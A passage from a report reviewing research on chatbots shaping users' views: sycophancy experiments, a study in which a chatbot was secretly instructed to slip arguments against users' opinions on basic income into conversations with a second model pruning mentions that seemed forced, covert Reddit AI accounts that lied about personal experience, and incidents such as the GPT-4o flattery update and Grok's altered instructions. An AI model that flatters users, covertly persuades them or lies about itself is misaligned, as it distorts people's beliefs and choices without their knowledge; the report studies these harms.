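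Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their opinions. This finding is less secure than the main one, because participants chose whether to accept suggestions and those who refused may have differed in other ways. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less than those who used the assistant, so writing with the assistant seems to matter. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or the AI's arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey. The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

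The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and Dolan reports that most denied that the assistant had influenced them. This is stronger evidence of unnoticed influence than equal ratings of likeability, because the researchers asked people directly about influence. The researchers measured attitudes only shortly after the writing task, so nobody knows whether the change would last a month or build up over a year of writing emails with the assistant.

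### Sycophantic advice

A sycophantic chatbot tells each user that they are right, so its influence depends on who is asking, whereas a biased writing assistant pushes everyone towards one position. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

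The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those who got approval in the real conflicts felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or put things right than those who got disapproval. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, up to 2.04 and 1.45 points, perhaps because participants knew only what they had read about the quarrel. When these participants wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had read approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproval.

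The experiments had no neutral condition, so this gap does not measure the harm done by sycophancy. If, for example, 60% would have apologised after a neutral reply, approval lowered the share by 10 percentage points and disapproval raised it by 15. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues did not measure quite the same outcomes, but the result suggests that their use of a disapproving chatbot for comparison may account for a good part of the gap they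 found.

The same researchers ran one of the few experiments on repeated use. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or were in a group without one. People with a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and they were no less intellectually humble. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The researchers detected little effect of three weeks of flattery on how people judged themselves, but it made people more willing to ask the chatbot again, which increases their exposure to any other slant it might have.

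Warning people about sycophancy seems to change their opinion of the chatbot more than its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective, but they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The labels may still have helped slightly, because the margin of error includes reductions of up to 0.20 standard deviations in how much people felt in the right, and the researchers had decided before the experiment that 0.15 was the smallest effect that would matter.

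People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. The gap in perceived uncritical agreement was wider in conversations about moral matters than in personal ones. The results with warning labels suggest that recognising flattery does little to protect people from it.

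It is less clear how closely the chatbots in these experiments resemble the ones people use. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that its deliberately sycophantic versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o agreed with and flattered users more than any ordinary model it tested. It also found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time, so progress in AI doesn't seem to increase flattery by itself. A single update can, however, as OpenAI found in 2025.

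### Changes in conduct

No experiment described here checked whether people went on to apologise in real life. The messages in the imagined conflicts come closest to conduct, but they had no real recipients. The donation and petition experiments measured real actions, but their chatbots were used to prompt action, not to change people's principles. The evidence that chatbots can change moral verdicts is good, the evidence that they can change principles is tentative, and nobody has yet shown a changed principle leading to changed conduct.

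Researchers could test this without pushing anyone towards a life-changing decision. They could have people discuss fairness with a chatbot, then a week later ask them to divide a sum of money with a stranger in what appears to be an unrelated study. Or, with everyone's consent, they could ask the other person in a participant's real quarrel whether the participant apologised.

### Whether a chatbot's moral advice can improve reflection

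Changing someone's moral judgement does not necessarily make it worse. Krügel and colleagues initially hoped that a chatbot with consistent advice could improve people's judgement, because human intuitions shift with irrelevant details such as the wording of a question. In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot's instructions were to make ratings "more justified and more reflective". Someone who sees little wrong with a teacher hitting a sleepy student may well have a better view after thinking about harm they had overlooked.

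The experiments that randomly assigned the direction of the advice count against this as a general explanation. The two chatbots that Lyu and colleagues built moved people by almost the same amount towards opposing theories, so they can't both have brought people closer to the right answers on the same dilemmas. Each person may still have responded sensibly to reasons that were new to them, as McKenna would allow. But which reasons they heard depended on random assignment, and outside a laboratory it would depend on the developer's choices.

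The experiments on sycophancy offer better support for the hopeful view. If the disapproving replies caused more people to admit fault, a chatbot had helped them see something their first reaction hid. However, the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong in every imagined conflict, so a chatbot that always disapproves would do well in such a test, and it would also talk blameless people into apologising. Testing whether advice improves reflection would also require cases where the user was not at fault, to check that the advice produces more apologies only from people who behaved badly.

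Even if such a chatbot existed, many people might not choose it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so some users do want to be questioned.

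Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that chatbots could ask questions that help people reason through a situation before offering any judgement. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing-assistant experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. If the woman did the same before asking about the job, she could later compare her view with what she had written and decide whether the chatbot had given her a good reason to change it.

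## Field experiments, campaigns and elections

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to spend time on it. A company that wanted to sway its users would have to wait for them to bring the topic up, or raise it unprompted and risk annoying them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how persuasive a chatbot is under those conditions.

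### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The service ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. Participants who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. All participants spent four weeks getting used to the service, and then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026.

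In the stealth group, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. A control group of 1,106 used the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but their final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot tried to change their mind about UBI.

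The chatbot's hidden instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, then mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation. Suppose a supporter of UBI asks how to budget after losing a job. The chatbot draws up the budget, then remarks that some people propose a basic income for everyone, though it would send a lot of money to people who don't need it. A second AI model checked whether each mention sounded natural. If the last paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw the reply.

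| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| The same shift on a 0–100 scale | About 1 point | About 12 points |
| Change in the share taking the chatbot's side on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
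| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The stealth effect is barely statistically significant. The researchers had registered a one-sided test, which detects only movement in the direction the chatbot argued, and the result passed it (p = 0.025). The top of the interval is about 2.4 points on a 0–100 scale, so a large average effect is unlikely. The overt conversation moved people about as much as laboratory experiments would predict, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

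The figures of 1 and 21 percentage points come from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards. They treated one survey question, on paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote and counted neutral answers as no. The two figures therefore reflect how many people crossed the cutoff between no and yes.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The stealth group averaged about 65 conversations over the whole period, or roughly eight a week. The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of these, or a little over two per person, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject.

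Exposure would have been even lower without the researchers' intervention. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across UBI. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and added suggested topics about money and the economy to the home page. They estimate that reaching the same number of people without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks. They had also picked UBI because it comes up easily. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

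Rare exposure explains less of the gap than these numbers suggest. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the instruction affected only people who had such a conversation because of it, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the smaller effect on people who did hear the argument accounts for the remaining factor of five.

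These participants barely moved partly because they heard so little about UBI. The sentences that named it totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. The effect probably also faded with time. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was about 0.14 standard deviations, twice the figure for the whole group. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

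A preliminary experiment on the same service showed that a covert instruction could change people's opinions when they discussed the slanted subject at length. For just over a week in July, the researchers gave some participants a chatbot with a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health, and gave others one with an instruction to present both sides. They paid everyone to discuss social media with the chatbot. The slanted chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). About 0.10 remained three weeks later, and by nine weeks the effect was 0.03 and no longer detectable.

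This modifies Simon and Mercier's argument about attention. Participants in the UBI experiment were reading the chatbot's answers, so they were paying attention in the ordinary sense. But they were thinking about a budget or a holiday, and a sentence about economic policy gave them little reason to reconsider anything. The woman with the frail mother, however, is asking about the same subject on which the chatbot favors one side, so her case looks more like the conversations about social media than the passing remarks about UBI.

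### What users noticed

The stealth group agreed slightly more than the control group that the service seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, with differences of about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The differences for the overt conversation were about ten times as large. The stealth group was also slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, again by about 0.13 points.

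Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion is bad for business because a company that pushed harder would drive users away. That's plausible, but the behaviour in the experiment doesn't yet show it. The stealth group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Participants were earning money for using it, so they had a reason to stay even if it irritated them. A real company's users wouldn't be paid to stay, but they could find it harder to leave because their files, history and habits are all in one place.

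### What one policy and eight weeks can show

The experiment is the best available evidence on the threat of a company quietly instructing its chatbot to promote one policy. A restrained version of this had little effect over two months, even though the researchers chose a subject on which they expected opinions to be easy to move. They expect smaller effects on more polarised issues or in a prominent election.

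The experiment can't detect a lean that was in the models from the start, because both groups used the same underlying models, and any effect those models had on everyone's views would cancel out of the comparison. Measuring such a lean, like the one in this report's opening example, would require a control group that used a different model or none.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether small influences add up. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect, but the chatbot argued its assigned side only about 1.2 times per person. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more of these arguments than those with the fewest (1.87 against 0.78), and their views shifted no more. But about one extra argument in eight weeks is a weak test of what several hundred might do over some years. The researchers dropped a second survey planned for four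 weeks later because the first effect was so small, and nobody knows how long that effect lasted.

More capable models could change the result, for example by bringing up UBI more often. The researchers used a classifier to flag messages that might have given the chatbot an opening to do so. It flagged about 18 conversations per person during the eight weeks, and the stealth chatbot brought up UBI in only 11% of them. Some of the openings were probably poor, but both the chatbot's caution and the users' choice of subjects limited exposure. A model with a better sense of what sounds natural might use many more openings before anyone noticed. The researchers add that they relied on an instruction alone, whereas a determined company could use post-training to make the model more persuasive or steer it towards biased sources.

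Two features of the sample may have made the stealth effect smaller, but neither can explain much of the gap between the stealth and overt effects, because the overt conversation worked well on the same people. Participants had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive material, which may have put them on their guard. They were also more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general, and engaged people tend to be harder to persuade.

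A chatbot slanted on many subjects would have far more opportunities to persuade people than one slanted on a single policy, but outsiders would also have more opportunities to detect the slant. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's answers, so an auditor who sends it the same questions every week could find a change that no individual user would notice.

### Secret accounts on Reddit

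Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum that already had an audience. People there publicly credit any comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts ranked above nearly all human users at earning that credit. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, presents the experiment as a response to warnings that malicious actors could use language models to manipulate public opinion at scale.

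Unlike laboratory participants, these people had not signed up for a study and were not paid to read. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that AI persuades only people who are trying to help a researcher. But they were an unusual audience, because they had come to the forum to have their views challenged. Crediting a comment also takes little effort and doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted.

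The lies make the result harder to interpret. Readers may defer to an account that claims personal experience of the issue, largely regardless of how good its argument is. The experiment is good evidence that AI can persuade strangers who want to hear arguments when it is free to lie to them, but it provides little evidence about how a chatbot that is open about being a chatbot affects its users.

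### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some political campaigns used chatbots to reach voters by text message. Usually a person writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots as another way to make voters feel "seen and listened to".

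Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the people one campaign targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The second figure may be too high, because in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political gives the same range for people who exchange ten or more texts, which might take only a few minutes. He also says that 5–10% of people respond, and that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000–30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The two rates are compatible if campaigns text the same people several times. These numbers come from a company that sells the service.

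Wisconsin Public Radio reported that a group supporting Chris Taylor in a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and that a little over 10,000 of them, about 1%, replied. If 15% of those who replied went on to have a long conversation, and each conversation was as effective as the overt one about UBI, then 1,500 conversations would win about 315 votes from the 1.1 million people texted. That estimate is probably still too high, because voters choosing a judge also hear from the other side, and those who reply may already have made up their minds.

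Simon's case for caution is strongest here. AI makes the conversation cheap, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods, once the cost of reaching voters is included. A campaign with $1 million to spend could then persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. This would be worth having in a close race, but the saving is much smaller than people might expect from software that can talk to everyone at once. Simon expects the same bottlenecks to limit good uses of persuasive AI, such as helping people quit smoking.

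His case depends on voters continuing to ignore the texts, which they may well do. One recipient told NPR that she gets up to five political messages a day and finds them "super, super annoying". The head of a nonprofit that helps Democratic campaigns with technology said texting had worked until campaigns overused it. Cheap AI conversations would give campaigns a reason to send even more texts.

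### AI-generated advertising and the late swing

Tadepalli argues more broadly that whatever moved voters in the midterms doesn't look like AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that, lost heavily. If AI messages had been changing minds, he says, voters should have swung late towards the side that sent most of them, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

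His figures mostly hold up. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the same total and says it is more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, but its 90% refers to the number of advertisements, not the money. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* (Kellner, 2026) reports that national polls forecast an average Democratic lead of 8.8 points and that the actual lead was nearly 14, the largest miss in any presidential or midterm election this century.

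Those figures are much more reliable than the inference drawn from them, partly because an AI-generated advertisement isn't a chatbot. The viewer can't object or ask a question, and the campaign may have used AI to make a picture of an opponent that would once have needed a film crew. If such advertisements fail, that is evidence about political advertising, which rarely moves many people however it is made.

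Timing is also a problem, because a poll misses a change of mind only if it happens after the interview. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 AI advertisements by 4 September, two months before the vote. By 21 October total spending was $137 million, nearly three-quarters of the final figure. Some of the later growth may come from researchers identifying more advertisements, but much of the spending came early enough for its effects to appear in the polls. Successful persuasion in September would have raised the Republicans' numbers in both the October polls and the November vote, leaving no gap between them.

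Polls also go wrong for other reasons, and by enough that they could hide a modest effect. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) attributes most of the 2026 miss to pollsters' models of who would turn out to vote. Kellner attributes about half of it to an unexpectedly large swing among young voters. The polls underestimated Donald Trump by about three points on average in 2016, years before ChatGPT, and did so again in 2024, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026). If AI messages had won Republicans half a point in the last week, a five-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden that gain.

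The same reasoning could just as easily support the opposite conclusion, because a polling error can fit almost any story about what moved voters. Young people generally use chatbots more, and they swung towards the Democrats by more than pollsters expected. Someone could argue that chatbots caused the swing, though there is no good evidence for this.

A more serious difficulty for this report's question is that unintended influence from everyday assistants would not show up as polling error. Suppose that two years of ordinary use had moved chatbot users one point to the left or right on some issue. They would give the changed opinion to pollsters and then vote on it, so the polls would be as accurate as before. Tadepalli limits his argument to deliberate political and social media persuasion, where it counts against a large, last-minute effect in the Republicans' favour, but it can't count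 against slow influence by assistants.

Campaigns could get a much better answer with little effort. The group in Wisconsin could have withheld texts from a random tenth of its list and then surveyed both groups of voters. With 110,000 people receiving no texts, it could also have checked public records to see whether the texts changed turnout.

### State-linked influence operations

Governments that want to sway foreign opinion have money, patience and few scruples, so they are likely to be early users of persuasive AI. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because they were getting none from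 other people.

This fits the low reply rates to campaign texts. But the scale measures spread, so an operation that reached a few hundred officials or journalists might score low and still matter a good deal. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, which are more likely to be clumsy. The first report dates from 2024, so it describes models far less capable than the ones that now beat champion debaters.

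Tadepalli's other example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found the network. Tadepalli doubts that such posts have ever changed anyone's mind. He may well be right, but no one has measured it, and fake accounts can have an effect without persuading readers. For example, a legislator's assistant who sees the same opinion two hundred times may conclude that it is popular.

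An operation could also publish material that chatbots will find and repeat, rather than trying to reach people directly. It would then reach the people who already use those chatbots and benefit from some of the trust they place in them.

### How chatbots answer voters' questions

Partisan groups in the United States already run websites that look like independent local newspapers, which journalists call "pink slime" sites. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether chatbots rely on them. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from a *Politico* article. NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues, and 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one pink slime site. In 7.7% of answers, these sites were the only sources cited in the text. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

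The result means that chatbots usually fail to warn people when they draw on these sites. The analysts based their questions on stories that 12 of the sites had recently covered, so it doesn't follow that half of all political answers draw on them. The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but if each chatbot got 24 questions, those rates represent just 7 and 17 answers.

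Six of the sites in the test leaned left and six leaned right, but the chatbots cited the left-leaning ones three times as often, in 36.3% of answers compared with 11.9%. The analysts suggest that this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more often. If so, all seven chatbots could acquire the same slant without any developer intending it.

Nobody knows how many voters see such answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 questions about politics a week, from research commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. This looks low given an Anthropic analysis, cited by Velez and colleagues, of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which found that 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If that share were typical and each of those conversations contained one question,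 650,000 questions would imply only about 11 million US chatbot conversations a week, although well over 100 million American adults use chatbots. The estimate probably counts something much narrower than all political questions put to chatbots.

Few chatbot conversations bear directly on elections. About 0.51% of the conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own service, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms. The share about political and social questions more broadly is perhaps ten times larger than the share about elections. Neither share would include moral influence through advice about work or family.

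The people who do raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people's opinions are usually the hardest to change. Older media research suggests why they might matter anyway. In the 1950s, Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld found that newspapers and broadcasts had little direct effect on most people's opinions. Any effect they had came through "opinion leaders", people who followed the news and discussed it with family and friends. *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* (Badouard, 2026), a French essay on whether chatbots can sway voters, starts from this research.

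If people still pick up political views from those around them, a chatbot could influence people who have never asked it about politics, through a relative who has. An experiment that surveys only users would miss this influence and would wrongly count the relative's friends as unexposed. Passing through other people could also weaken the influence, because people tend to side with their own group, and a friend who repeats a chatbot's odd opinion will soon hear objections. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by surveying the families and friends of people in an experiment like the one on UBI. The French presidential election in April 2027 will be an early opportunity. Badouard asks how many voters will ask a chatbot on the morning of the first round whom to vote for, based on their past months of conversation. The chatbot could then draw on everything it has learned about the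 voter, who would be giving their full attention to a subject that the stealth chatbots in the experiment could seldom bring up.

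## Conversation records and incidents from deployed chatbots

In most chatbot conversations, no researcher chooses the subject or writes hidden instructions, and only the companies that run the chatbots can see these conversations in large numbers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

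### How the Anthropic study classified conversations

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when they normally do the opposite. It might also draft a public comment that they send without noticing it misstates their view.

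A transcript seldom shows what someone valued beforehand, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. A small Claude model first removed conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as technical help. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for false beliefs is mild if Claude fails to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot. For value judgements, the rating is mild when someone occasionally asks Claude's opinion, moderate when Claude becomes the judge of right and wrong, and severe when the person leaves all moral judgement to Claude. For actions, the scale runs from asking "should I send this now?" to leaving decisions in many areas of life to Claude.

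| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates, which Anthropic published in its summary of the study, are low, but chatbots have a great many conversations. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million a day, the volume that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration. That makes 700 million a week. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, so the weekly count would be

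700,000,000 × 0.00076 = 532,000

This is a count of conversations, and one person in a crisis might account for dozens of them. It also depends on other chatbots and their users resembling Claude and its users, but the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

The severe rates are also sensitive to small errors in the ratings. Opus 4.5 came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Moderate cases of potential false belief are about five times as common as severe ones. If the model had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total.

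### What people asked for, and what they did afterwards

Rates differed widely from the overall average depending on the subject. About 40% of conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. For relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8% in the paper and 9.5% in Anthropic's summary. The woman with the frail mother would be asking about one of the subjects where people most often rely on Claude's judgement instead of their own.

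In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely disputed Claude's answer. Claude typically judged someone's character, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told the user what to do. False beliefs usually began with a suspicion the user offered, and Claude seldom invented facts outright. Claude would confirm the suspicion, the user would build on the confirmation, and the belief would grow more elaborate as the conversation went on.

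In a few conversations, the researchers found signs that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In another 0.018%, people had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

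The researchers found no such signs for value judgements, but their method was very unlikely to detect any. It relied on people expressing regret within the same conversation, and someone who has adopted a chatbot's values has no reason to regret it.

The study is also poorly suited to detecting a slight lean like the one in the opening example. A conversation counts as "none" if Claude offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. The chatbot in that example gave both sides, so the conversation would probably be rated "none", or "mild" at most. Mild potential to distort value judgements appeared in one conversation in 70, which would be 10 million a week at the volume above. The researchers examined only moderate and severe cases in detail. The model that rated the conversations was also a Claude model, so it might share any lean it was supposed to detect.

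The severe cases are serious for the people involved, but they do not obviously move a population in one direction. One person came to believe that intelligence agencies were stalking them and another that they were a prophet, so the agreement in direction, *c*, in the formula for the average shift would be close to zero. Verdicts on relationships could push many people the same way. If Claude usually tells people in unhappy relationships to leave, it could gradually change what many of them think partners owe each other. The researchers counted how often Claude gave such verdicts, but did not measure whether it favoured leaving over staying.

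### The trend over time and users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise probably does not fully explain it, because the rate rose over several months instead of jumping suddenly. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations.

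Better models could produce such a rise without any change in how people use them. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are potentially distorting and 500 are complaints about poor answers. If the model improves and the complaints fall to 250, the potentially distorting share rises from 2% to 2.7%, although there are still 20 such conversations. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Since sycophantic agreement was the most common source of potential false beliefs, this is some reason to think the increase came from the users or from which conversations they chose to rate.

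Users gave potentially distorting conversations a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect advice that people come to regret, but not false beliefs that people still hold.

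This matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 prompts written to invite distorting answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not substantially change the share of distorting replies. The bias in users' ratings had not clearly carried over into that model, but the model did little to reduce such replies.

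Outside researchers have begun to get similar access. Anthropic ran a pilot in which teams from Stanford and Oxford each had about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 analysed for their own studies. Anthropic paid for the analyses. Even with wider access, such records still lack a control group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that was trained more directly on users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

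During this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded agreement because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

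OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread reports of excessive flattery. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's own monitoring had also convinced it that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The sycophantic version was therefore in use for up to five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged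 that a single default personality could not suit all of them.

Few older influences on opinion could change so much personal advice in two days. But the change would not necessarily shift everyone's views in the same direction, since sycophancy pushes each person the way they already lean.

Nobody knows how many people changed a belief or a decision because of the update. OpenAI was unusually well placed to find out, because it had run an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing them with users who kept the old one. If it assigned people at random, as is usual in such tests, this was a field experiment on sycophancy under ordinary use. OpenAI measured how much people liked the model and how they used it. A few survey questions about their recent quarrels and decisions would also have shown whether the model had affected their judgement.

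### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on his social network X. In February 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions so that it briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company said an employee had made the change without approval (Nolan 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

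At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's instructions again, and it began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. When a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it replied with an account of attacks on white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours. xAI said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that X users were the first to notice the problem in both February and May. It also reports that Grok later questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, which xAI attributed to the same change.

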